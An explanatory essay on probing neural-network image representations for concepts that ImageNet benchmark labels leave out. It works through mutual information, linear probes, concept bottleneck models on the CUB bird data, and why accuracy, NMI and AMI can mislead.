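# Probing representations for concepts that benchmark labels leave out

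## What can a representation hold that benchmark labels do not name?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a category, such as "French horn". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the category through a long series of arithmetic steps, using millions of constants set by training on example images. The network first converts the photograph into a list of numbers, called its *representation* of the photograph, and its final step computes the category from that list alone. Formally, the representation of an image x is a vector f(x) of D numbers. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) examines a layer of ResNet-50, a standard network design, where D is 2,048. Most of the networks in the study are self-supervised, meaning that they train on images without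 category labels. These networks return no category, so finding out what they have learned requires examining their representations.

Researchers usually compare networks on a benchmark, a dataset with an agreed answer for each input. That answer is called the *benchmark label*, written Y. A representation made of two thousand numbers can record more about a photograph than a label that is just a short name, but what else it records is an open question.

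### One name per picture

The best-known benchmark of this kind is the ImageNet challenge, which its organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). They took 1,000 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and chose them so that no category is a subtype of another. They collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and gave each one exactly one label. A closed list of categories like this is called a *label taxonomy*. Practical convenience shapes it as much as any theory of what matters in a picture. For example, the organisers dropped "New Zealand beach" in 2011 because a new task required programs to draw a box around the object, which is hard to do for a beach.

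A photograph labeled "French horn" might show a musician playing the horn on a stage. The label leaves out the person, the stage and the brass, each for a different reason. ImageNet has no class for people in general. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) counts three classes of people among the thousand: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. "Stage" is one of the thousand classes, but each image gets only one label, and here it names the horn. "Brass" is also in ImageNet's published class list, but there it means a memorial tablet or plaque, not the metal.

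Benchmark labels often leave out things that appear in the images. Yang and colleagues ran a face detector over 1,431,093 ImageNet photographs, paid crowd workers to correct its output, and found at least one face in 17% of the photographs. The share was 47.64% for photographs of musical instruments and 1.69% for photographs of birds. These rates understate how often people appear, since a musician with her back to the camera has no visible face.

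*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) examines omissions of the "stage" kind, where the taxonomy has a word for an object but the label leaves it out. The team relabelled all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, which researchers use for scoring. They found objects from several ImageNet classes in 33.3% of the photographs and no ImageNet object in 3.8%, and they judge about 12% of the original labels wrong. Earlier recounts had put the share of photographs with several valid labels between 11% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to an initial rule of marking every visible object, so the figure depends partly on how thoroughly annotators look. They also report that the single label on a crowded photograph typically came from the search query that had retrieved it, which often did not match the most prominent object.

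Relabelling on this scale removes the limit of one label per image but mostly keeps the existing taxonomy. The team added a few attributes, such as "reflection" and "crowd", but every object name still comes from the same thousand classes. The annotators added "T-shirt" and "sock" to one photograph of a fountain, but they could not add "person" because it is not one of those classes.

### Four variables

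Testing a network for the missing properties first requires a list of them. A *concept vector*, C, is a list of yes/no entries that record which of many concepts an image contains. The one that Laina and colleagues use has more than 1,300 entries for objects, scenes, materials, textures and a few other properties. Separately trained classifiers, which they call experts, fill in the entries because annotating a large dataset by hand for every entry would cost too much. The last variable, the *cluster* K, is a coarse version of the representation. An algorithm sorts the vectors f(x) into a fixed number of groups by distance, and K is the index of the group that contains f(x).

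| Symbol | Name | Value for the French horn photograph |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) | representation | 2,048 numbers, none of which comes with a name |
| Y | benchmark label | "French horn" |
| C | concept vector | person: yes; stage: yes; brass: yes; dog: no; and so on |
| K | cluster | one group out of, say, 1,000 |

Laina and colleagues write y(x) for the concept vector, which is easy to misread as the benchmark label. C is also a fixed list, though a longer one. If a network separates photographs by a property that appears in neither Y nor C, a test with these variables will not identify that property.

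### Information in bits

A claim such as "the representation carries information about people" needs a unit, and information theory supplies the bit. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone looks at it:

H(C) = − Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

The sum runs over the possible values c, and p(c) is the share of images with that value. A yes/no property that holds for half of all images has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin. A property that holds for every image has an entropy of 0. *Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty about C that remains, on average, for someone who already knows Y:

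H(C | Y) = Σ p(y) H(C | Y = y)

*Mutual information* is the difference between the two, the average number of bits that knowing one variable saves in describing the other:

I(C; Y) = H(C) − H(C | Y)

The mutual information between Y and C is never negative, is zero when the variables are independent, and is symmetric, so Y provides as much information about C as C does about Y.

The face counts from Yang and colleagues allow a small worked case. Imagine a collection with equal numbers of bird photographs and instrument photographs. Let C be the single entry "a face is visible" and let Y be "bird" or "instrument". Faces appear in 1.69% of the birds and 47.64% of the instruments, so in 24.7% of the whole collection, which gives H(C) = 0.806 bits. For someone who knows that the picture shows a bird, 0.124 bits of uncertainty remain. For an instrument, 0.998 bits remain. The average of those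 two is H(C | Y) = 0.561 bits, and therefore

I(C; Y) = 0.806 − 0.561 = 0.245 bits.

The label removes less than a third of the uncertainty about faces. Learning that a picture shows an instrument makes faces *harder* to predict (0.998 bits of uncertainty, up from 0.806), which is possible because the label only has to reduce uncertainty on average. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is about the instrument pictures. A representation that separates instrument pictures with a face from those without could supply close to one bit per instrument picture that the label does not provide. ImageNet's real labels divide instruments into 26 classes instead of one, which can only reduce the remaining uncertainty or leave it unchanged.

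### Probes, and why they stay simple

Nobody can read these quantities directly off 2,048 unnamed numbers, so researchers estimate them with a *probe*, a simple predictor trained to find out what can be learned about one set of variables from another. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points inside a network. Each probe takes the vector h from some layer, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b, and converts the result into a probability for each class. Training adjusts only W and b, and the network stays frozen.

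Alain and Bengio fitted their probes to the benchmark's own classes, but the same method works for any annotated property. In *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) trained probes for eleven properties of ImageNet pictures that are not themselves classes, including "furry", "shiny" and "wooden".

The reason for keeping the probe small comes from a theorem, the data processing inequality. A network computes f(x) from the image and nothing else, and processing cannot add information, so

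I(f(x); C) ≤ I(x; C).

No representation computed from an image can contain more information about it than the raw image does, but it can make that information easier to use. When Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probe misclassified 99% of the validation images from the raw pixels and 31% from the network's last block. The pixels already contained the information, but in a form that a linear rule could not use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a dump of hexadecimal digits for the same lion. The digits contain more information than the photograph, but a person could not readily use them to recognize the lion.

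A probe that is itself a large neural network could learn to recognise people from raw pixels, so it might also succeed on almost any representation that retains the relevant detail. Its success would then be very little evidence of how the network under study arranges images. Laina and colleagues point out that, with no limit on the probe, the best possible one would take the raw image as its input and skip the representation altogether.

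A linear probe can miss a property that the representation does record if no linear rule picks it out, so a failed probe does not establish that the property is absent. This is partly why researchers still disagree about how complex a probe should be; de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues cite work that recommends linear probes and work that recommends more complex ones. A linear probe's success is easier to interpret, but it shows only that, on the images tested, something in the representation lets a simple rule predict the property.

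### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of probing tend to run together three questions about these variables:

- Does C predict Y? This concerns I(C; Y).
- Does f(x) carry C? This concerns I(f(x); C).
- Does f(x) carry C beyond what Y already tells? This concerns I(f(x); C | Y) = H(C | Y) − H(C | Y, f(x)).

Whether the concepts predict the label depends on the concept list and the taxonomy, not on the representation, which does not appear in the formula. "Person", "stage" and "brass" describe both a trombonist at a concert and a horn player, so they cannot single out the label "French horn", whichever network is under study.

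Whether f(x) carries C depends on the network, but the answer can be yes solely because C is correlated with the label. Suppose that, for the earlier collection of birds and instruments, a network's representation records only "bird" or "instrument". A probe on that representation would still gain 0.245 bits about faces, because instruments tend to come with players. That gain therefore isn't enough to show that the network represents faces.

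To avoid this problem, one has to compare photographs that share a label. A network that records only the class then scores zero. A network that distinguishes horns with players from horns on their own scores above zero, up to the 0.561 bits of uncertainty that the label leaves in the example. Only this comparison can show that a representation holds something the benchmark labels leave out, and its answer does not follow from the other two. Concepts may predict the labels badly even when the representation holds no information about those concepts beyond what the labels provide.

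A benchmark score cannot show whether a representation holds a concept that the labels leave out, because it measures only how well the network predicts Y. In the ImageNet challenge, a program submitted up to five guesses per picture and received full credit if any of them matched the label. For the picture of the horn player on stage, a guess of "stage" received no credit. Two networks could get identical marks on every picture even if one separated the players from the lone horns and the other mixed them together.

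Benchmark accuracy can stay almost the same when the faces in a dataset are obscured. Yang and colleagues blurred the faces in a copy of ImageNet, which contains more than half a million of them, then trained standard networks from scratch on the blurred pictures and tested them on blurred pictures too. Accuracy was 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points lower than for networks trained and tested on the original pictures. When they covered the faces with a flat grey patch instead, it was 0.3 to 1.0 points lower. These figures don't show whether the networks trained on clear faces ended up with different representations of people.

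## What does it show if other concepts predict the benchmark labels poorly?

In an appendix, Laina and colleagues trained a linear model to predict a photograph's ImageNet label from its concept vector, and it was right for 46.8% of photographs. They took this as a sign that their concepts carry information that the labels do not. That conclusion is probably correct, but the 46.8% is a poor reason to believe it, because it measures how much of the label's information the concepts lack, not how much information they add.

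### The concept list

The list has 1,343 entries, which Laina and colleagues put together from eleven sets of categories:

| Group | Set of categories | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Open Images object classes | 600 |
| | COCO "things", such as person, dog, bicycle | 91 |
| Scenes | Places-365, types of place | 365 |
| | SUN attributes, such as man-made or natural, enclosed or open | 102 |
| Materials | COCO "stuff", such as sky, snow, wall, grass | 91 |
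| | MINC materials | 23 |
| Textures | Describable Textures | 47 |
| | Basic colours | 11 |
| Other | Whether the picture contains text | 1 |
| | Sentiment: positive, neutral or negative | 3 |
| | Photographic style | 9 |

Almost every set had its own expert model. Laina and colleagues ran the experts on ImageNet and converted their outputs to yes/no entries. The Open Images expert, for example, draws boxes around objects and gives each a confidence. They kept the objects with a confidence above 0.5 and discarded the boxes. The COCO expert assigns every pixel to a category, and they marked a category "yes" if it appeared anywhere in the image. They tried stricter rules for this expert, but accepting every category that appeared worked best.

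Some experts return exactly one answer per photograph. The Places-365 expert picks one of its 365 places even for a close-up of a beetle with hardly any background, and the MINC and texture experts pick one material and one texture. For photographic style, the team used CLIP, a model that scores how well a sentence fits a picture. They wrote eight sentences, including "macro photography" and "a painting", and recorded the best match if it scored at least 0.5. Otherwise they put the photograph in a ninth, background class. They describe the sentiment expert as somewhat unreliable, and the other experts make mistakes too, so the concept vector is an estimate of what a photograph contains.

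Elsewhere in the study, Laina and colleagues add the 1,000 ImageNet labels to this list. Here the label is the prediction target, so it cannot also be an input.

### The 46.8% result

The linear model is a concept-to-label probe. It works like the linear probes of Alain and Bengio, but its input is the concept vector instead of a layer of a network. Each concept present adds a fixed positive or negative amount to each label's score, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. For example, "dog" can raise the scores of all the dog breeds in ImageNet, and "snow" might then raise the husky's score more than the others.

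Besides the accuracy of 46.8%, Laina and colleagues report a normalized mutual information (NMI) of 64.2 and an adjusted mutual information (AMI) of 54.2. Both measure how much information the predicted and true labels share, on a scale up to 100. The AMI is lower because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Accuracy was significantly lower when they left out the object concepts that overlap with ImageNet's labels, but they do not say by how much.

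Whether 46.8% counts as poor depends on the comparison. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would be right about 0.1% of the time, so the concepts provide a great deal of information about the label. But the linear probe that Alain and Bengio attached to the last block of a ResNet-50 was right for 69% of validation images. The concepts probably fall short of this because they are coarser than the labels. Laina and colleagues remark, in a different experiment, that ImageNet's labels differ from their other object categories mainly in being finer, and they give dog breeds as the example. A model given only the information that a picture shows a dog on grass will often get the breed wrong.

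If a model predicts the label "beagle" poorly from the concept "dog" because "dog" is vaguer, the label contains information that the concept lacks. The poor prediction then doesn't show that the concept contains anything the label leaves out.

### Four breeds and three concept lists

The two kinds of missing information correspond to two conditional entropies:

H(Y | C) = H(Y) − I(C; Y)

H(C | Y) = H(C) − I(C; Y)

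H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concepts are known. Low accuracy is evidence that this uncertainty is large, but it isn't proof, because a linear model can miss patterns. If no method could exceed 46.8% accuracy with these concepts, H(Y | C) would be at least −log₂ 0.468, or about 1.1 bits.

For the concepts to hold information beyond the labels, H(C | Y) has to be above zero.

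For example, a benchmark might contain equal numbers of photographs of beagles, poodles, Siamese cats and Persian cats, labeled by breed. The four labels are equally likely, so their entropy is H(Y) = 2 bits. We can compare three possible concept lists for this benchmark.

Someone who knows that the picture shows a dog can guess the breed with at most 50% accuracy, because they still have to choose between beagle and poodle. But the breed determines whether the animal is a dog or a cat, so the concept shares its full 1 bit of entropy with the label, and H(C | Y) = 1 − 1 = 0.

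If half the photographs of every breed were taken indoors and half outdoors, the location doesn't help predict the breed, so the best possible accuracy is 25%, the same as guessing. The breed doesn't help predict the location either, so H(C | Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

If the concepts are breed and whether the animal is indoors or outdoors, accuracy is 100% because breed is the label. The eight combinations are equally likely, so H(C) = 3 bits. The concepts share 2 of those bits with the label, so H(C | Y) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

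| Concept list | Best accuracy | H(Y \| C) | H(C) | I(C; Y) | H(C \| Y): bits beyond the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoors or outdoors | 25% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Breed, and indoors or outdoors | 100% | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A concept list that predicts the labels with 50% accuracy may add no information beyond them, while lists with 25% and 100% accuracy may each add one bit. Accuracy alone therefore does not show whether a concept list adds anything to the labels.

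Removing the object concepts from the real list also shows why low accuracy is not a sign of complementary information. Accuracy fell, but deleting entries can never increase the information that a list adds to the labels. If C′ is part of C, then H(C′ | Y) ≤ H(C | Y), because everything that C′ records about a photograph is also in C. In the example, deleting the breed from the longest list lowers the accuracy from 100% to 25%, but the list adds 1 bit to the label both before and after.

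### Repairing the argument

Subtracting one of the two formulas above from the other gives

H(C | Y) = H(Y | C) + H(C) − H(Y)

With this identity, the inference from low accuracy also requires that the concept vector have at least as much entropy as the label, H(C) ≥ H(Y). Then the uncertainty left about the concepts given the label is at least as large as the uncertainty left about the label given the concepts. The dog-or-cat list fails this condition because its entropy is 1 bit and the label's is 2 bits.

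ImageNet's labels have an entropy of about 10 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 1,000. The entropy of a vector with 1,343 entries is very likely higher, even though many of the entries occur together (snow and mountains, for instance). Laina and colleagues do not estimate it. If it is above 10 bits, the concepts must contain information beyond the labels whatever the accuracy, and the 46.8% is not needed to show this.

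More directly, H(C | Y) is zero only if all photographs with the same label have the same concept vector. The concept list includes human faces, which Yang and colleagues found in nearly half of ImageNet's instrument photographs. That entry would add nothing to H(C | Y) only if each instrument class had faces in all of its photographs or in none, which is very unlikely. So the concept vector almost certainly varies among photographs with the same label, as Laina and colleagues concluded. Some of this variation may be noise, since an expert model's random mistakes also differ from one photograph to the next, and H(C | Y) includes them along with real differences.

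### A test that leaves out the network

Even an exact value of H(C | Y) would describe only the concept list and the labels. The 46.8% figure would be the same for all of the more than twenty networks that Laina and colleagues evaluated, and even for a broken network that returned an identical vector for every photograph.

What the experiment can do is check whether a concept list is suitable for the main test. The information that a representation holds about the concepts beyond the labels has an upper limit:

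I(f(x); C | Y) ≤ H(C | Y)

The limit is zero for the dog-or-cat list, so no network could show extra information on it, however much its representation held. A researcher who used that list would wrongly conclude that the networks had learned only breeds. For the indoors-or-outdoors list, the limit is 1 bit, and a network can score anywhere from zero to 1 bit. Reporting H(C | Y) in an appendix, or just how often the entries vary within a label, would have justified the choice of concepts better than reporting an accuracy did.

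We can still reasonably expect the networks to hold some of this extra information. Most of them were trained without labels, so a label that mentions only the horn did not lead them to discard information about the horn player. Many of these networks learned by producing similar vectors for two altered copies of the same photograph. If the player is visible in both copies, representing her helps with that task.

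This is a reason to run a test and cannot replace one. The test has to compare photographs that share a label, and in terms of clusters the quantity to estimate is

I(K; C | Y) = H(K | Y) − H(K | Y, C)

One probe predicts the cluster from the label alone, a second predicts it from the label and the concepts, and the difference in their performance estimates the gain. In the example, if a network puts indoor and outdoor photographs of each breed in separate clusters, the gain from the indoors-or-outdoors entry would be 1 bit. Laina and colleagues ran an experiment of this form in the main part of their study. Their claims about what the networks represent depend far more on that experiment than on the 46.8%.

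### From bird attributes to species

Other researchers build concept-to-label predictors into their classifiers, and their experience shows how hard it is to judge a concept list by how accurately it predicts labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a classifier into two parts. The first predicts a list of concepts from the photograph, and the second predicts the label from those concept scores alone, so that a person can inspect the scores and correct the wrong ones. Koh and colleagues cite systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals this way, before networks trained directly on labels overtook them.

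Koh and colleagues' best-known test uses CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The second part of their model is a single linear layer from attributes to species, so it has the same form as the probe that Laina and colleagues used. When the two parts were trained separately, the model classified 76.0% of test photographs correctly. Training them together raised this to 80.1%, and an ordinary network without the concept requirement reached 82.5%.

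The attribute labels used in training describe species rather than individual photographs, so these results may not show that 112 attributes contain most of what is needed to tell 200 species apart. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If annotators marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". They also dropped the rarer attributes, which reduced the original 312 to 112. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) puts the cut-off at ten species.

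After the vote, all photographs of a species have the same concept vector, and no two species share one. A linear layer can then work as a lookup table by giving each species one point for every matching attribute, since only the correct species matches on all 112. With the true attribute labels as input, accuracy is 100%. H(C | Y) is zero because the species determines every attribute. The concepts therefore predict the labels perfectly and add no information to them, a combination not found in any of the three animal lists.

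In the same study, Koh and colleagues graded arthritis from knee x-rays, using ten clinical signs that radiologists had assessed for each x-ray separately. Two knees with the same grade can have different signs, so these concepts can add information to the label.

The original bird annotations, one set per photograph, are also available. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared them with the species-level versions of the same 112 attributes and found that the two agree on about 82% of entries. Keeping only the annotations that workers were surest of raised this to 84%, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw an attribute in the photograph that the species vote had marked as absent. This can happen, for instance, when males and females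 look different and the attributes of the less photographed sex are outvoted. In other cases the species has an attribute that the photograph hides, such as the leg colour of a swimming bird.

Saralajew and colleagues then predicted the species from the true per-photograph attributes, using a linear model, a small neural network and a method based on decision trees. The small neural network did best, with 37.5% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing. This is the closest counterpart in the bird data to the experiment by Laina and colleagues. The concepts do vary within a label here, but the annotations show this directly, so it doesn't have to be inferred from the low accuracy. Some of that variation is annotation error. A single paid worker annotated each photograph, and some workers described a bird's tail when only its head was visible. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5%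 as a rough reference value, not a ceiling.

Bottleneck models are far more accurate than the true attributes alone would allow. One that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the per-photograph attributes reached 58.2%. Its concept scores are graded numbers that a network computes from an image of the whole bird, so they can carry clues to the species that the attribute names do not express. A bottleneck model's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to how well its named concepts predict the label.

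### Complete for which purpose?

Researchers on bottleneck models call a concept list complete if it contains everything needed to predict the label. Two studies from October 2026 disagree about whether the same 112 bird attributes are complete. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats the list as complete because the attributes predict the species perfectly, and creates an incomplete version by cutting the list to 22. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB a concept-incomplete dataset. The studies disagree because the attributes are a complete description of each species after the vote but an incomplete description of what annotators saw in each photograph.

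Completeness in this sense can also be a matter of degree. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) measures it before training any bottleneck model. For each of many sets of 50 attributes, a linear classifier predicts one of 200 classes from the true attribute values. The measure is this classifier's cross-entropy, which reflects the uncertainty left about the right class, divided by the cross-entropy of a classifier that uses only the class frequencies. The ratio is 0 if the attributes determine the class and 1 if they don't help predict it. Across the 80 sets chosen for the study, it ranged from 0.597 to 0.863, so even the best set removed only about 40% of the uncertainty.

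This is a better measure than accuracy because it accounts for how confident the predictions are, but it still concerns H(Y | C). For the three animal lists, the ideal ratio would be 0.5 for dog or cat, 1 for indoors or outdoors, and 0 for breed plus location. The last two lists have ratios of 1 and 0, yet each adds 1 bit of information beyond the label.

For someone building a bottleneck model, how well the concepts predict the labels is the right quantity to measure. If the list lacks something that the label depends on, correcting the concepts may not correct the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested models whose concept scores carry extra information about the label. Several of them stopped responding properly to corrections when the bird attributes were incomplete. With all 112 attributes, supplying the true values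 improved these models, though some only slightly.

Newer bottleneck models draw their concepts from wider sources. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes versions that take concepts from a language model, an existing concept bank, or a sparse autoencoder, which is a network that splits a representation into many separate components whose meanings aren't specified in advance. Most of these versions still end in a linear layer from concepts to labels. High accuracy in that layer again shows that the list is sufficient for the label, but it gives no information about the horn player if the label is "French horn" whether or not she is present.

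*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find out what a list of concepts lacks by examining the representation itself. The paper illustrates the method with a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, one distance grows as the other shrinks. When the traveller dives into the ocean, both shrink together, which reveals that the description lacks the concept of depth. The method looks for similar contradictions inside a network by comparing the directions that correspond to known concepts with unnamed directions found by a sparse autoencoder. In simulations, the resulting score was higher on a round Earth, where depth affects the two distances, than on a flat one, where it does not.

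The score separated the two cases only when Parisini and colleagues weighted each direction by its influence on the predicted label. Without the weighting, the difference was not statistically significant. Their method therefore suits missing concepts that matter for the label. A concept that the label predictor does not use would receive no weight, even if the network represented it clearly.

A made-up dataset allows a more direct check, because its designers know which concept they left out. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses pictures of robots and a concept list that omits foot shape. One of the models tested was a concept embedding model, a bottleneck model that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. A probe on those vectors identified foot shape with 99% accuracy for foot types absent from the model's training data, after the probe itself was trained on robots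 with those types. Probes trained only on familiar types were between 30% and 90% accurate on the new ones. The model's internal vectors therefore did represent the missing concept, but in a form that did not carry over reliably from familiar feet to new ones.

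## What do accuracy and mutual information each measure?

Most of the probe results so far are accuracies, but testing whether a representation holds more information than the labels requires a measurement in bits. Accuracy can't be converted into bits because it measures only how often predictions are right, regardless of what the wrong predictions are.

### Equal accuracy, unequal information

Suppose two models sort photographs into 1,000 equally common classes, and each is right half the time. The label has an entropy of log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits.

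The first model confuses each class with only one look-alike. If it predicts "beagle", the picture is equally likely to show a beagle or a basset. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the prediction provides 9.97 − 1 = 8.97 bits of information about the label.

The second model spreads its errors evenly over the other 999 classes. Whether its prediction is right is again uncertain by one bit, and in the half of cases where it is wrong, another log₂ 999 = 9.96 bits of uncertainty remain about which class is correct. The total remaining uncertainty is 1 + 0.5 × 9.96 = 5.98 bits, so the prediction provides only 3.98 bits. The two models have the same accuracy, but the first provides more than twice as much information.

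A label can also carry information about a concept without improving accuracy. In the earlier collection of bird and instrument photographs, 24.7% of all pictures show a face, so always guessing "no face" is right 75.3% of the time. Learning that a picture shows an instrument raises the chance of a face to 47.64%. That is still below half, so the best guess remains "no face" and accuracy stays at 75.3%, even though the mutual information between the label and the presence of a face is 0.245 bits.

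Mutual information has a limitation too, because it ignores the names of the labels. A model that calls every beagle a poodle and every poodle a beagle is always wrong about these dogs, but its answers still identify the breed perfectly. Swapping names is a serious fault in a classifier, but we want to ignore it when we evaluate clusters, because the number an algorithm gives a cluster is arbitrary.

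### Estimating information from a probe's loss

A probe usually returns a probability for each possible answer, and its *cross-entropy* is the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the correct answer. Let A be whatever the probe receives, B what it predicts, p the true probabilities and q the probe's. Then

E[−log₂ q(B | A)] = H(B | A) + E[log₂ (p(B | A) / q(B | A))]

The last term is the average cost of using the wrong probabilities. It cannot be negative. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so E[log₂ (q/p)] ≤ log₂ E[q/p], and E[q/p] is at most 1 because the probe's probabilities sum to 1. Cross-entropy is therefore at least the conditional entropy, and

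H(B) − cross-entropy ≤ H(B) − H(B | A) = I(A; B)

A probe that predicts faces from the labels "bird" and "instrument" would ideally give probabilities of 1.69% and 47.64%. If it gives 10% and 40% instead, its cross-entropy is 0.611 bits, and the estimate of mutual information is 0.806 − 0.611 = 0.195 bits, a little below the true 0.245. An overconfident probe that gives 0.1% and 99.9% has a cross-entropy of 2.69 bits, so its estimate is −1.89 bits, even though its accuracy is 73%. A negative estimate means the probe is bad, since mutual information can't be below zero.

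The cross-entropy must be measured on photographs that the probe did not train on. A probe can memorise its training examples, which lowers its loss on them without improving its predictions for new ones. Laina and colleagues, who use this bound for their main test, hold back 20% of the photographs for this reason.

*Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) derives the range that such an estimate can take at a given accuracy. The range depends on the lowest probability the probe gives to a correct answer. With 1,000 balanced classes, 50% accuracy and a lowest probability of one in a million, the estimate could lie anywhere between about −5 and 9.5 bits.

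Choi and colleagues regard this as an extreme case that is unlikely in practice, and they found accuracy to be a good stand-in for information in their own experiments on a speech model. But the two measures sometimes disagreed. The experiments compared a linear probe with fine-tuning, which retrains all the later layers of the network as if they were the probe. For recognising words, fine-tuning always gave the higher information estimate, but its accuracy was slightly lower in the earlier layers.

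### How much information does 46.8% accuracy guarantee?

Accuracy does set a minimum on the information. *Fano's inequality* gives the most uncertainty that can remain after a prediction Ŷ that is wrong with probability e:

H(Y | Ŷ) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1)

M is the number of classes, and h(e) is the entropy of a yes/no variable with probability e. The limit holds because we can tell someone who has only seen Ŷ the true class in two steps. We first say whether the prediction is right, which takes h(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, we name the correct class among the other M − 1, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The limit is exact when the errors are spread evenly, as in the second model above.

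The concept-to-label probe was right for 46.8% of photographs, so its error rate e is 0.532. If the 1,000 labels are equally common, the remaining uncertainty about the label is at most 0.997 + 0.532 × 9.964 = 6.30 bits. The predictions therefore share at least 9.97 − 6.30, or about 3.7 bits, with the labels. Since the probe computes its predictions from the concept vector alone, the concept vector contains at least that much information about the labels. The true figure could be much higher, depending on which labels the probe mixes up, so this result does not show that the concepts predict the labels poorly.

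### Why does the same experiment score 64.2 and 54.2?

The NMI and AMI that Laina and colleagues report beside the accuracy do depend on which labels the probe mixes up. In a neighbouring experiment they compute both scores from a probe's predictions, and presumably they did the same here. Normalized mutual information divides the information by the average of the two entropies:

NMI = 100 × I(Ŷ; Y) / ½[H(Ŷ) + H(Y)]

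A score of 100 means the two labelings match perfectly, apart from the names of the labels. Other versions divide by the smaller entropy, the larger entropy or the geometric mean of the two, but the arithmetic mean is the most common.

I(Ŷ; Y) is computed from a table that counts photographs, with a row for each predicted label and a column for each true label. With 1,000 labels, the table has a million cells. If the test set contains a fifth of ImageNet's training photographs, or about 256,000, the table averages only one photograph for every four cells. Even random predictions would then leave most cells empty and put two or three photographs in some, and this unevenness would make the computed mutual information greater than zero.

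Adjusted mutual information subtracts it. Klede, Schwinn and colleagues (2023), in *FastAMI*, give the definition

AMI = 100 × (I − E) / (½[H(Ŷ) + H(Y)] − E)

E is the average mutual information over all reshufflings that keep each group's size unchanged. A random labeling scores 0 on average, and a perfect match still scores 100.

We can work out E from the two published scores if we assume that the true and predicted labels each have an entropy of log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, and that both scores use the arithmetic mean. An NMI of 64.2 then corresponds to 0.642 × 9.97 = 6.4 bits of mutual information, and E has to be about 2.2 bits for the AMI to be 54.2. The formula in *FastAMI* also gives about 2.2 bits for 256,000 photographs spread evenly over a table of this size, so chance agreement can account for the whole gap between the two scores.

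E would be about 4.4 bits with only the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set, so NMI scores from test sets of different sizes are not comparable when there are this many labels. The estimate from held-out cross-entropy needs no such correction, because the probe's probabilities are fixed before testing. It also uses all of those probabilities, whereas NMI and AMI use only the top guess. In the face example the top guess is always "no face", so the mutual information calculated from a table of guesses would be zero.

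### Too many groups

Normalized mutual information (NMI) can give a high score to a grouping that contains no information. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) uses the extreme case of an algorithm that puts every item in its own group.

Suppose we have eight photographs, two of each of the four breeds from the earlier example, and we put each photograph in its own group. This requires no knowledge of the photographs, so the mutual information should be zero. But every group contains a single breed, so the counting formula gives no uncertainty about the breed once the group is known. The mutual information therefore comes out as 2 bits, the highest possible value. The eight groups have an entropy of 3 bits, so the NMI is 2 / 2.5, or 80 out of 100.

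Mutual information can be understood as the number of bits we save when we send someone the breed of every photograph and they already know the groups. Jerdee and colleagues trace the error to the usual formula's assumption that the receiver also has a table of how many photographs in each group belong to each breed. With one photograph per group, that table already gives the breed of every photograph. Their *reduced mutual information* subtracts the bits needed to send the table, which leaves no saving. AMI is also zero here, because every reshuffling produces the same 2 bits.

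Their second criticism concerns the division by the average entropy. The average includes the entropy of the grouping under test, so a grouping can lose points for being detailed. Two groupings of a large collection of the four breeds show how this happens:

| Grouping | Its entropy | Information about breed | NMI | Divided by breed entropy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breed, and indoors or outdoors | 3 bits | 2 bits | 80 | 100 |
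| Beagle, poodle, or any cat | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 86 | 75 |

The second grouping has the higher NMI, even though it can't separate the two kinds of cat and the first determines the breed completely. This matters for probing because sorting photographs by location as well as by breed would lower a representation's NMI with the labels, and location is the kind of information that benchmark labels leave out.

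Jerdee and colleagues recommend combining the two corrections. Their measure divides the reduced mutual information between the grouping and the reference by the reduced mutual information of the reference with itself. The measure is asymmetric, so swapping the grouping and the reference changes the result. For example, you can infer the countries from a list of cities, but not the reverse.

In tests on algorithms that divide artificial networks into communities, ordinary NMI often favoured one that found far too many. It even gave that algorithm positive scores where the community structure was too weak for any method to detect. The adjusted and reduced measures largely agreed with each other.

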